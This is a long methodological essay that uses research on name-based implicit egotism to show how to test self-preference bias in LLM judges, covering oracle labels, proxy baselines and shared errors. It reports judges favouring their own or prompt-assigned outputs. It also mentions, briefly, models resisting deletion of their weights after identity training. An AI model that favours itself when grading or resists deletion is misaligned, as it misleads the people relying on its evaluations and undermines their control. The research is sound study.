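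The researchers compared the share of donors with the hurricane's initial just before and just after it struck. The share rose for every hurricane they considered, and overall R was 1.24 (p = .008). An R of 1.24 means that if 10 percent of donors had the initial K before a storm called Katrina, 12.4 percent would have it afterwards.

None of the explanations for the marriage and dentist findings applies to hurricane donations. Forecasters take the names of Atlantic storms in alphabetical order from lists drawn up years in advance, so a storm's name is unrelated to the donors' age, ethnicity or home. Donors do not name the storms, which rules out reverse causation. Different storms may well attract different donors, such as more people from the affected region, but there is no reason for their initials to match the storm's each time. The design is close to an experiment that randomly assigns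 different letters to the same appeal.

The result is good evidence that the shared initial matters, but weaker evidence about why. Keith may like the name Katrina slightly more than other people do, or he may notice it more often in the news and so think of donating. Whether the feeling is positive or negative is also open to dispute. Simonsohn attributes the donations to people liking what is connected to them, whereas Chen cites the same study as evidence that people distance themselves from bad things associated with them. Someone might give money because they dislike sharing an initial with a catastrophe.

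Simonsohn also took seriously a group of studies by Nelson and Simmons (2007), who reported that students whose first names begin with C or D get worse grades. These studies controlled for age, country of origin and race. In one of them, the effect appeared only among students who liked their own initial, a pattern that family background would not easily explain. The same article reported that baseball players whose names begin with K, the scorers' symbol for a strikeout, strike out more often. McCullough and McWilliams found that this effect shrank greatly when they gave more weight to players with more turns at bat.

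By 2016, Simonsohn had become more pessimistic. Nautilus' *Are You More Likely to Be a Baker If You're Named "Baker"?* (2016) reports that he had since analysed about 14,000 job interviews to see whether interviewers gave higher ratings to candidates who shared their initials or whole name. He found no effect. This counts against the hypothesis in a setting where an effect should be most likely, because the choice between rating a candidate 3 or 4 is often close to a toss-up. Simonsohn considered the question "as reasonably close to settled as one may expect". But he did not publish the analysis, so other researchers can't check how many of the pairs shared a name or how small an effect the data could have revealed.

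### People who work for their own name

One large study also reported an effect on people's choice of employer, which is usually a more consequential decision than giving to charity. Medical Xpress' *Could your initials influence where you choose to work?* (2008) described the study, by Frederik Anseel and Wouter Duyck, psychologists at Ghent University. They compared the surname initials of 528,007 Belgian employees, about a third of the country's full-time workforce, with the initials of their employers. Matches were more common than expected for every letter of the alphabet, with an overall R of 1.13.

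Simonsohn objected that family firms often carry the family's name and employ its members. Anseel and Duyck had left out the self-employed, but not, for example, a partner in a law firm named after its partners. Language is another possible confound, because companies and people tend to have Flemish names in Flanders and French names in Wallonia. Simonsohn compared the hundred most common surnames in each region and found that the distributions of initials differed considerably.

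Simonsohn then tested American records of political donations from the 2004 campaigns, which list each donor's employer. PsyPost's *Does your name dictate your life choices?* (2011) reports that the donors' initials matched their employers' more often than expected, as in Belgium. But when Simonsohn also looked at the first three letters, the effect of sharing only the first letter dropped away, while sharing all three was associated with a 64-fold increase in matches. If people were drawn to employers that shared their initial, the effect should still appear when only that letter matches. A three-letter match is more likely to mean that the person and the company have the same name, often because the employee or a relative founded the firm. Simonsohn's example was Walt Disney, who worked for a company beginning with D because he had named it after himself.

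This shows that founders and their families can produce the pattern, but not that they explain all of it in Belgium. The Belgian data included the first three letters of both names, so a similar check was possible. Simonsohn had suggested it to Anseel and Duyck by email, along with a comparison against letter combinations whose bearers choose similar employers. When he wrote his 2011 article, he did not think anyone had done either.

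### Later studies with more controls

Some of the original evidence that Simonsohn had left alone also weakened. In the study of cities named after saints, the surplus of men depended on one city. Without St. Louis, 1,729 men shared their city's name, fewer than the expected 1,981. In *What's in a Name*, Dyjas, Grasman and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data, letting the effect vary between cities. The data were about 1.5 times as likely if names had no overall effect as if they had a positive one, which is almost no evidence either way. For towns containing a surname, such as Smithville, the same method favoured a positive association by about 75 to 1. Founders often named these towns after themselves, so stronger evidence of an association does not make egotism a better explanation of it.

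Pelham and Carvallo took up the question again in 2015 using newly released census data and, according to Nautilus, controlled for gender, ethnicity and education. They reported that men with surnames such as Baker and Farmer worked in the matching occupation more often than chance predicted. The controls address some of Simonsohn's main objections, but not the possibility that men inherited their occupations. Many of these surnames began as descriptions of a person's job, and sons often followed their fathers into a trade. A man named Farmer may farm because his family owns a farm, and controlling for ethnicity or education would not remove that effect.

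Their second study reported that people disproportionately marry someone who shares their birthday number. This is the more interesting of the two results because ethnicity and family trades are unlikely to explain it. Clerical mistakes could still contribute, for example if a clerk copies one partner's date of birth into both boxes. Checking the dates against separate birth records would settle the matter. A test for an excess of couples whose dates differ by a single digit would miss this kind of error, because it produces only exact matches.

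Online dating offers much larger samples and quicker decisions. *Polar Similars* analysed more than 421 million potential matches on the dating app Hinge, which shows a user's first name and the initial of their surname. Pairs with the same initials had 11.3 percent more "effective matches" than other pairs. The rates were about 0.13 and 0.12 percent, a difference of roughly one match per 10,000 potential matches. The result held after a control for religion, but age and ethnicity could still explain much of it.

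Chatterjee, Mishra and Mishra (2023) looked for the effect in text instead of in records of individual people. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, or vector, learned from the words that tend to appear around it. The standard measure of how close two words are is the cosine similarity of their vectors a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two word vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If "Dennis" and "dentist" appear in similar contexts, their similarity will be relatively high. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *New psychology research reveals surprising link between your name and your life*, describes a study of 3,410 first names that used embeddings trained on web pages, Twitter, Google News and Google Books. After controlling for gender, ethnicity and the frequency of the names and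 professions, the researchers found that names were closer to professions and cities with the same initial. The pattern persisted across the decades of the twentieth century and was weaker where more people had access to higher education.

The breadth of the data makes it unlikely that a few odd names produced the result. But embeddings record how people write rather than which jobs they choose. Writers like alliteration, so a novelist may well name a dentist Dennis. Articles about implicit egotism also put "Dennis" and "dentist" side by side. The frequency controls may not remove every distortion that word frequency causes in embeddings. To connect the similarities with life choices, researchers would have to show that the similarities predict the jobs of real people with those names, after accounting for age and background.

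### Judges who share a defendant's initial

The criminal court data have random assignment, which the marriage and job studies lack. In New Orleans, the court clerk assigned cases to judges by drawing marked balls from a bingo machine. Using 47,371 rulings from 1988 to 1999, Chen compared the sentences that the same judge gave to defendants who did and did not share the judge's first initial, and controlled for case type, date and the defendant's initial.

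In New Orleans, sentences were about 8 percent longer when the judge's and defendant's initials matched. The 95 percent interval is wide, roughly 1 to 16 percent, but Chen reassigned the names at random 200 times and never got as strong a result. In 2.7 million Chilean sentences from 2014 onwards, the increase was 2 percent for a matching initial and about 4 percent for a matching first name, and the estimates were much more precise. Chen analysed the logarithm of one plus the sentence in days, which includes defendants who received no sentence. New Orleans judges were less likely to give a matching defendant no sentence, so part of the 8 percent increase comes from defendants who received a sentence instead of none.

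Random assignment makes age, ethnicity and geography poor explanations for the result. It remains unclear whether the result supports implicit egotism, since the judges were harsher to people who resembled them. Chen proposes that a shared initial connects the judge with a criminal, and that the judge punishes the defendant more severely to protect a favourable self-image. But Chen also cites Jena and colleagues (2018), who found that police officers were more lenient with speeding drivers who shared their name. Those drivers had done something wrong too, so the theory needs to explain why resemblance leads to leniency in one case and a longer sentence in the other. If researchers can count either outcome as egotism after seeing the data, only a result of exactly zero would count against the theory.

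## First step: state the claim and list its rivals

Researchers can avoid a theory that fits every result by writing down their claim before they collect data. They also need to list the results that would refute it and the other causes that could produce the results it predicts. "This model favours itself" is too vague a claim, because it can mean at least four things.

### Four claims

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
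|---|---|
| 1. Higher score: the model scores its own output higher than other output. | Its own output gets an equal or lower average score on the same tasks. |
| 2. Surplus: the model favours its own output more than equally good output by others. | Equally good output by another model does just as well. |
| 3. Ownership: the model favours output because it recognises the output as its own, or because a label says so. | Scores stay the same both when researchers change the label and when they hide every clue to authorship. |
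| 4. Stable self: the favour attaches to the model itself, across tasks and wordings, and not to whatever a prompt calls "you". | The favour moves when the prompt assigns another identity, or disappears in another task or wording. |

The higher-score claim is the easiest to test, and it is false for some models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. They then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing who had picked them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher on average than the other sets, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. Kimi's result is poor evidence of bias, since nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best.

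A high score for a model's own work also means little until we know what the alternative was. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between product descriptions written by a person and by a model. They chose their own descriptions over the person's 78.8 percent of the time. They also chose other models' descriptions over the person's 77.5 percent of the time, so nearly all of the apparent self-preference was a general preference for model-written text.

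Across products, paper abstracts and film summaries, a model's own text had an average advantage of 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment could easily have missed an advantage of one or two points. For comparison, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than human judges did.

Testing the surplus claim requires a measure of quality, such as the matched inferior answers that Roytburg and colleagues use. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, instead uses human verdicts and a group of control judges. Suppose a judge prefers answers from its own model family in 62 percent of comparisons, while people prefer them in 55 percent. The judge's excess is 7 points. If six control judges have an average excess of 5 points for the same answers, only 2 points are particular to this judge. In PRIMEAPE's actual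 results, this remainder was positive for most pairs of judge and related model. However, only two of the judges rated answers from their own model, so most of this evidence concerns related models.

### Ownership without a surplus

The ownership claim can be true where the surplus claim is false, as in the story-ingredient experiment. When the judges did not know who had picked a set, they scored their own sets only 0.003 points higher, after adjustment for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge. This figure excludes two judges that gave nearly the same score to everything. With them included, the difference was 0.18 points, but it was no longer significant when the analysis let the effect vary between judges.

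The researchers then attached labels to sets that each judge had scored about equally. A set labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than the same set with a label crediting another language model. Whether the label was true made no detectable difference. Labelling a set as the judge's own therefore raised its score, although the scores given without labels had shown no clear excess that ownership could explain.

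Conversely, a judge might prefer its own text to equally good text because of the style, without identifying the author. Żatuchin cites two studies that found no consistent ability among ten models to recognise their own writing, so researchers can't assume that a judge knows which answer is its own.

### What the stable self would have to be

Lehr and colleagues changed the name in GPT-4o's system prompt to test whether the model would still favour itself. Under its real name, GPT-4o gave the self-favouring answer in 94 percent of its word pairings against Gemini. When the prompt identified it as Gemini Flash, the figure fell to 0.2 percent. GPT-4o switched just as completely to favouring Kingo, a model the researchers had invented, when the prompt gave it that name.

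Lehr and colleagues conclude that the models associate "me" with "good", and that the prompt determines who "me" is. This supports a version of the ownership claim, but it is evidence against a stable self in GPT-4o, because the model favoured whichever identity the prompt gave it. Such favouritism can still count as self-regard, as it does when a person praises a stranger's essay they have mistaken for their own. But people do not usually give up their own name because someone tells them they have another.

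Some models switched less completely. DeepSeek v3.2 favoured the name DeepSeek over Mistral in 96 percent of pairings under its true identity, and in 61 percent when the prompt said it was Mistral. A stable self would produce this remaining preference, but so would training about the product.

For the claim to be true, the system must also favour itself across tasks. In a follow-up to the story-ingredient experiment, the same judges rated research proposals on a ten-point scale. Labelling a proposal "your own" raised its overall rating by about 0.2 points but lowered its feasibility rating by about 0.1.

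Researchers must also define what counts as the model itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) considers five candidates: the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), the running process together with its current conversation, the model family, the goal, and the model's preferences. Hao and Ho described an identical copy to five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and asked whether that copy was the model itself. Fewer than 1 percent of the answers were yes. After they trained versions of these models on statements that a model is its weights, the share rose to 70 percent.

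Most judging experiments count a text as the judge's own if the same weights produced it in an earlier session. This definition is reasonable, but these results suggest that a model may not identify with such a copy. If researchers leave the definition open until they have the results, they can count favour towards any of the five candidates as a success.

### Causes that carry over from the name studies

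Most of the causes Simonsohn found behind the name effects have a counterpart in language models, and each one predicts something that self-regard does not.

| Cause in the name studies | Counterpart in models | Prediction that differs from self-regard |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ancestry: people called Patel marry within a community where the name is common | Model family and shared training data | The judge favours its relatives' output as much as its own. |
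| Age cohort: more Walters than Dennises have retired | Training date, and the names the model had read about by then | Other companies' models with training data from the same period rank the names in the same order. |
| Place: parents in Georgia often choose the name George | Website, interface and system prompt | The preference changes when researchers alter the rest of the setup but keep the line that names the model. |
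| Reversed causation: a founder gives his name to a town | The model writes in a style it already rates highly | The judge gives equally high scores to other authors who use that style. |
| Bad records: a phone book lists "Locksmith California" as a person | Mislabelled authorship | The preference disappears when researchers correct the records. |

**Family.** Models from the same developer can share preferences. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The suggested reason is that models with a common architecture or training data may evaluate answers similarly. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, included 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Judges were somewhat less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable, after allowing for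 each judge's strictness and each model's general performance.

Neither finding shows that a judge scores an answer higher because of which model wrote it. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never score their own output, so any favour the study measures towards a judge's own model family must be family preference rather than self-preference. Researchers can then test whether a judge favours its own output more than output from other models in its family. This resembles Simonsohn's test among couples with Vietnamese surnames.

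Żatuchin made a similar comparison using results from Tan and colleagues. Four models each answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. Compared with passages from unrelated models, a model's own passages had an advantage of 0.20, and passages from other models in its family had an advantage of 0.16. Most of the apparent self-preference could therefore be family preference, though neither estimate is precise with only four models.

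**Training date.** A model learns about people and products from text available when its training data was collected. Lehr and colleagues also asked models to pair good and bad words with the heads of AI companies. When the prompt gave GPT-4o its true name, the model favoured OpenAI's Sam Altman over Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 80 percent of pairings, but over Google's Sundar Pichai in only 38 percent. Gemini also ranked Pichai above Altman, even when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues attribute the ranking to how well known the three men were. If so, the ranking could change in models trained on more recent text, whatever those models are called.

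The result may depend on where the model is tested. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own name on the website, but this preference almost vanished through the API without a system prompt, falling to 51 percent against Claude and 53 percent against Gemini. When Lehr and colleagues added one line giving the model its name, the preference rose above 90 percent against both rivals. The missing name explains most of the gap here. Websites also differ from APIs in their tools and other instructions, so a test through the API does not establish how the model treats people who use the website.

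**Reversed causation.** *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats response style and the data used in later stages of training as possible sources of self-preference, and tries to reduce self-preference by changing both. Beliefs can have the same effect. Żatuchin points out that, in the two-passage experiment, a model's own passage restates what the model already believes. A model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia will write a passage saying so and later prefer that passage to one naming Sydney. It should prefer the Canberra passage just as strongly if someone else wrote it.

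If the records wrongly credit a stronger model's answers to the judge, a fair judge will appear to favour itself. Random mistakes make a real preference look weaker, because they mix other models' answers with the judge's own. Correcting them should therefore make it look stronger.

These mistakes are easy to make because companies release several versions under one name. In Laurito and colleagues' data, "GPT-3.5" means one release for products and films and another for paper abstracts. The comparison was sound because the same release wrote and judged the text within each task. It would have been unsound if one release had judged the other's text and the result had been labelled "self".

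### An identity can be assigned at random

Researchers cannot randomly assign names to babies to test whether names affect careers, but they can change the name in a system prompt for a random half of the trials. The same model then answers under both names, so model family, training date and writing style cannot explain a difference between the two halves.

Researchers can randomise what the prompt calls the model, which makes the ownership claim much easier to test than implicit egotism. This helps less with the stable-self claim, because they can't randomise which model it actually is. If DeepSeek still favours its own name when the prompt calls it Mistral, random assignment shows only that the prompt did not remove the whole preference. The remaining preference is an observed association, like the surplus of dentists called Dennis, and needs the same search for other causes.

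### Rivals that people's names do not have

**Following instructions.** A prompt that says "You are ChatGPT" may work as a request to speak on ChatGPT's behalf. If that is the only reason the model favours ChatGPT, an instruction to be impartial should remove the favouritism, whereas self-regard could survive it. When Lehr and colleagues told the models to be "neutral and unbiased", GPT-4o's self-favouring pairings against Gemini fell from 94 to 84 percent, while Gemini's stayed at 99 percent.

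These results are weaker evidence against role-playing than they look. The task required one of two names beside every word and included the line "Please do not answer randomly", which made it difficult to give a neutral answer. GPT-4o could still refuse, and did so in 65 of the 480 queries with this instruction. The averages excluded those refusals, which may have been the responses that followed the instruction most closely.

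Rating tasks make it easier for a model to be neutral, because it can give two job candidates the same score. Lehr and colleagues had the models rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot, each tied either to the identity assigned in the prompt or to a rival. In the six versions with Claude as the rival, they estimated how often a randomly chosen rating for the option tied to the assigned identity would be higher than one for the rival's option. The instruction to be neutral lowered this estimate only from 66.1 to 64.9 percent. This result is better evidence that the effect is more than simple compliance.

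A judge may choose its own answer because of the **order** in which the two appear. If so, it will choose the other answer when they change places, whereas a judge acting from self-regard will keep choosing its own. In the 27 runs where Żatuchin could check for an order effect, the rate of choosing the first text ranged from 11 to 92 percent.

Showing every pair in both orders prevents position bias from creating a false preference, but the bias can still hide a real one. A judge that always chooses the first answer will choose its own half the time, whatever it would otherwise prefer. Position decided 72 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's comparisons involving its own product descriptions, and 26 percent of those involving other models' descriptions. In the raw counts, the model therefore seemed to favour its own descriptions 19.5 points less than the others. Among the items where it made the same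 choice in both orders, it favoured its own by 1.9 points more.

**Developer training about the product.** Companies train models to describe themselves, which may also teach them to speak well of the product. A preference learned this way should cover the names and facts in the training but not a name the model has never encountered. Self-regard, by contrast, should extend to a new name once the model accepts it as its own. It is therefore hard to explain GPT-4o's preference for Kingo by product training, but such training could easily explain DeepSeek's remaining preference for its own name.

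Training can give a model preferences that its training data never states. Hao and Ho trained models only on plain descriptions of what a model is, filtering out any preferences or value judgments. Models that had learned to identify with their weights then rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. A developer might produce a similar effect just by teaching a model facts about itself. Training would then be the cause of the model's self-regard rather than a rival explanation for it, and researchers would have to test how far the favour extends.

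Training can also hide a preference. According to Hao and Ho, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, forbids the assistant to pursue self-preservation as an end in itself. Politeness can also affect the results. In the website experiment by Lehr and colleagues, models sometimes put their own name beside every word, good and bad, typically explaining that it would be inappropriate to give a competitor the bad ones. The researchers excluded those trials from the main analysis, but including them did not change the overall pattern.

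**Recognising a test.** A model may infer that it is being tested for bias and give the answer it expects the experimenter to want. If so, its preference should differ between an obvious test and the same choice within ordinary work, a difference that self-regard gives no reason to expect. The word-pairing task is obviously artificial, so Lehr and colleagues also posed as managers seeking advice and did not tell the models that the situations were invented.

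A model could still have guessed that it was being tested. The file on one job candidate listed a business degree, two years of marketing experience and the candidate's belief that GPT-4-turbo would transform life on Earth while Claude was overrated. Few real applications contain such a comparison. A more convincing test would take real applications that happen to mention an AI product, and change only the product's name.

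## Finding the right baseline: better answers and hard questions

A fair judge comparing its own answers with another model's should vote for itself as often as its answers are better. That rate is 50 percent, the same as a coin flip, only if its answers are better half the time. If they are better on 70 percent of the questions, a judge that votes for itself 60 percent of the time is underrating its own work. Treating any rate above 50 percent as favouritism, whatever the model, repeats the mistake of expecting Dennis, Jerry and Walter to supply equal numbers of dentists without accounting for the men's ages.

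Oracle labels give a better expected rate. An oracle label is an outside verdict on which of two answers is better, and it can come from an answer key, running code, people or uninvolved models.

### Votes for the better answer

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave judges three kinds of task with checkable answers: maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (MBPP+), checked by running the code. Eleven models from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory votes counted as a tie.

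The models that did best on the tasks also voted for themselves most often, with correlations of about 0.8. They were usually right to do so. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, 96.6 percent of the votes that Qwen2.5-72B gave itself went to the correct answer. (The 72B stands for 72 billion weights.)

The same model looks much worse on the questions where its own answer was wrong and the other was right. It voted for its wrong answer 86 percent of the time on MATH500 and 73 percent on MMLU. A strong model can do this and still be right in most of its votes for itself, because it is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge has the correct answer in 95 of 100 comparisons, and votes for itself in 93 of those 95 and in 4 of the other 5. Then 93 of its 97 votes for itself, or 96 percent, are correct, but it has also voted for itself in 80 percent of the comparisons where its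 answer was wrong.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* treated the majority vote of three uninvolved models, the "gold judges", as the correct verdict. A judge's bias is the share of comparisons it awards to itself minus the share the gold judges award to it.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B answered the same 500 requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. Qwen voted for itself 52.3 percent of the time, but the gold judges preferred its answers 54.5 percent of the time, so it slightly underrated itself. Llama split its votes evenly and would have passed a test against 50 percent. It still overrated itself by 4.5 points, because the gold judges preferred its answers only 45.5 percent of the time.

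The researchers checked the gold judges against human annotators on 100 requests. The gold judges preferred the larger of two Llama models 66 percent of the time, and the annotators did so 63 percent of the time. But the two groups agreed on only 74 of the individual verdicts. They would have agreed on about 54 if they had voted independently at the same rates. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel in an overall average. They cause more trouble when a researcher selects only the questions a judge lost, because the judge's answer was actually better on some of them.

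### Questions the judge could not answer

In the same research, the smallest models looked by far the most biased. When judging its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B rated itself 41.7 points higher than the gold judges did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

Random voting could produce the small model's result. If a model's answers are better only 8 percent of the time and it votes at random, it will vote for itself in 50 percent of comparisons and have a bias of 42 points, even though it prefers neither answer.

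Judging an answer often takes the same knowledge as writing one. A model that can't solve an equation will struggle to tell a correct solution from a plausible wrong one. Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between how accurately models did a task and how accurately they judged it. So a judge tends to do badly on the questions where its own answer was worse, which are the ones where it could wrongly favour itself. Oracle labels show which votes were wrong, but a wrong vote may come from favouritism or from a guess.

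### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg and colleagues separate these explanations in two steps. They first split a judge's bias according to whether its own answer was better or worse. The example values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| J | The judge, which also wrote one of the two answers | |
| R | The reference model, which wrote the competing answer | |
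| s(J) | The probability that the judge votes for its own answer over R's on a given question | |
| Acc | The share of questions on which J's answer is better, according to the oracle labels | 0.6 |
| LSP | Legitimate self-preference: the average of s(J) over the questions where J's answer is better | 0.8 |
| ILSP | Illegitimate self-preference: the average of s(J) over the questions where J's answer is worse | 0.4 |
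| SP | The self-preference score: the average of s(J) over all the questions | 0.64 |

The self-preference score combines the two groups of questions:

SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

A perfect judge would always vote for the better answer, so its score would equal Acc, or 0.6. The bias is the distance from that score:

Bias = SP − Acc = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

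In the example, the bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04. The 0.16 is unearned credit, from votes for the judge's worse answers, and the 0.12 is unrecognised merit, from votes that its better answers should have received but didn't. The bias is small because these two much larger errors mostly cancel out.

The formula can also make a judge that always guesses, and so has no preferences, appear biased for or against its own answers, depending only on how good they are. Its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc. That is 0.42 if its answers are better 8 percent of the time and −0.4 if they are better 90 percent of the time.

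Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP because a judge gets undeserved credit only when it votes for its own worse answers. A perfect judge has an ILSP of 0, but one that guesses has an ILSP of 0.5, so a high ILSP doesn't establish favouritism.

### Replacing the judge's answer with a proxy

Their second step is to measure how often the judge would have voted for a bad answer that was not its own.

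1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than R's.
2. Find another model, K, whose answer to that question is also worse than R's. This is the proxy answer.
3. Ask the judge to choose between K's answer and R's, in both orders, and record s(K), the average probability of a vote for K's answer.
4. Subtract to get Δs = s(J) − s(K), the extra probability that the judge gives to its own bad answer.
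5. Average Δs over all such questions.

If several models gave worse answers than R, the researchers use all of those answers and average the results. The proxy answers have the same role as the lawyers in Simonsohn's study of Dennis the dentist. Question difficulty affects the vote in both comparisons, but only one contains the judge's own work.

In the example, the judge gave its own worse answers an average probability of 0.40. If it gives the proxy answers 0.36, the surplus is 0.04, and nine-tenths of its apparent favouritism would have occurred even if neither answer had been its own. The surplus matches the bias calculated above only by coincidence. It applies to the 40 percent of questions that the judge lost, so it adds just 0.4 × 0.04, or 0.016, to the overall self-preference score.

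A paired t-test then checks whether chance could explain the surplus. It divides the average Δs by its standard error, √(Var(Δs)/N), where Var(Δs) is the variance of the differences and N is the number of questions in the comparison. The test is one-sided, so it checks only for a surplus above zero.

The results for the Qwen models on AlpacaEval look different with the proxies. The reference answers come from Llama 3.1 70B, and the figures are average vote probabilities in percent.

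| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer (ILSP) | Vote for a proxy answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8 | 32.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

The smallest model voted almost at random. Larger models voted less often for their own worse answers, but their votes for other models' worse answers fell even faster. The smallest models therefore look the most biased by ILSP and the least biased by the surplus. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues also found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference bias and can worsen it.

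### How much self-preference was left

Roytburg and colleagues applied the proxy baseline to 37,448 comparisons, repeating four earlier sets of experiments with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. The surplus over the baseline was still statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, and it was zero or negative in 21.

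On average, the judges kept about a tenth of their self-preference, but some kept a third and others went well below zero. In a simple average of the 54 results, about 7 percent remains, or about 12 percent without the four results on news summaries.

Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU is among the clearest positive cases. The model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0 percent and the proxies' wrong answers 42.7 percent, a surplus of 19.3 points. The surplus ranged from 9.5 to 33.6 points across all seven reference models. Question difficulty accounts for most of the 62 percent, but it can't easily explain the surplus.

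GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on news summaries. These experiments repeated work by Panickssery and colleagues, who had linked self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own text. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 49.2 percent and the proxies' inferior summaries about 67 percent, a surplus of −17.8 points. On XSum, a second news dataset, the surplus was −22.8 points.

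GPT-4's proxies were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer models. Their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when both were worse than the reference, so it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-4 was biased against its own writing.

One proposed remedy is to have judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they did this, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they compared the votes with those for proxies. Llama 3.3 70B's surplus on MMLU fell from 23.3 points without written reasoning to 9.7 with it, but Qwen2.5-7B's surplus on MATH500 rose from 9.4 to 18.9, although the 9.4 comes from only 29 problems.

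### How well the proxies match

The GPT-4 result exposes the method's main weakness, which is that it matches answers only on their outcome. Suppose the reference answer deserves 9 out of 10, the judge's answer 8 and the proxy answer 3. The judge's and proxy's answers are both worse than the reference, so the method treats them as a match. But an impartial judge that sometimes makes mistakes will choose the 8 over the reference more often than it chooses the 3, and this will look like self-preference.

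The same mismatch could explain part of the trend among the Qwen models. When the 32-billion-parameter model loses to Llama, its answer may be only slightly worse, whereas some of the proxy answers may come from much weaker models. If larger judges are better at spotting very poor answers, the surplus would then grow with judge size even if the judges did not favour themselves.

Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by comparing each judge's overall success against the reference with the average success of its proxies. The two figures were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence against a large mismatch across the whole study, but a judge and its proxies can win equally often and still lose by different margins. That is most likely to be a problem for summaries and open-ended requests, where quality is a matter of degree. The researchers also checked whether including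 proxies from the judge's own model family was masking a preference for related models. Removing those proxies barely changed the results.

Another weakness is that models produced the oracle labels. The three gold judges agreed moderately well, with κ ranging from 0.60 to 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5 labelled the news summaries. Random labelling errors should affect the judge's answers and the proxies' in much the same way. A bias shared by the gold judges is more dangerous. If they mark down a style that only the judge under test uses, they will label some of its good answers as worse, and the judge will then show a surplus for voting for answers that are in fact good.

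Most of the models are also old, including the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Researchers can't simply rerun the same tests on newer judges, because the method depends on the judge making mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's result on MATH500 already comes from only 20 problems, and a stronger model would leave even fewer. To test current models this way, researchers need questions that those models often get wrong.

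Roytburg and colleagues offer another argument that is weaker than the proxy comparison. They measured the uncertainty of each vote by its entropy, which for a probability p is

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 for an evenly split vote and 0 for a vote made with certainty. Among the questions that judges lost, average entropy was similar for their own answers and the proxies', and the researchers took this as evidence that narcissism does not cause the uncertainty. But entropy does not measure which answer a vote favours. If a judge gave its own bad answers a probability of 0.8 and the proxies' bad answers 0.2, the entropy would be 0.72 for both, even though the probability for its own answers was 60 percentage points higher.

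### Repeating a mistake without favouring its author

Even a proxy answer of the right quality can be a poor match if it contains a different mistake. Suppose the correct option in a multiple-choice question is C, but the judge chose B and the proxy chose D. If the judge would still choose B when grading, it may give its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the proxy's 0.3. The surplus is 0.5, but the judge might have given 0.8 to B whoever had chosen it.

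This is a shared error, in which the judge makes the same mistake when it answers a question and when it assesses the answers. A judge that is guessing will split its votes between two answers it can't tell apart, but a judge with a firm false belief will consistently choose the answer that matches that belief. Shared errors could explain why Qwen2.5-72B so often voted for its own wrong answers on tests where it was usually right.

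Researchers can test this by using only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. In the example, another model's B would replace the D. Roytburg and colleagues did so on MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, then averaged each judge's results across the three benchmarks. Three of the eleven judges still had a clear surplus.

| Judge | Surplus with all proxies | Surplus with proxies that made the same error |
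|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 |

The other eight had a surplus below zero. Shared errors may account for some of Qwen2.5-72B's original surplus, but the standard errors are about 2 points, so chance could also explain much of the drop. Llama's surplus grew, though it should have shrunk if shared errors were the cause.

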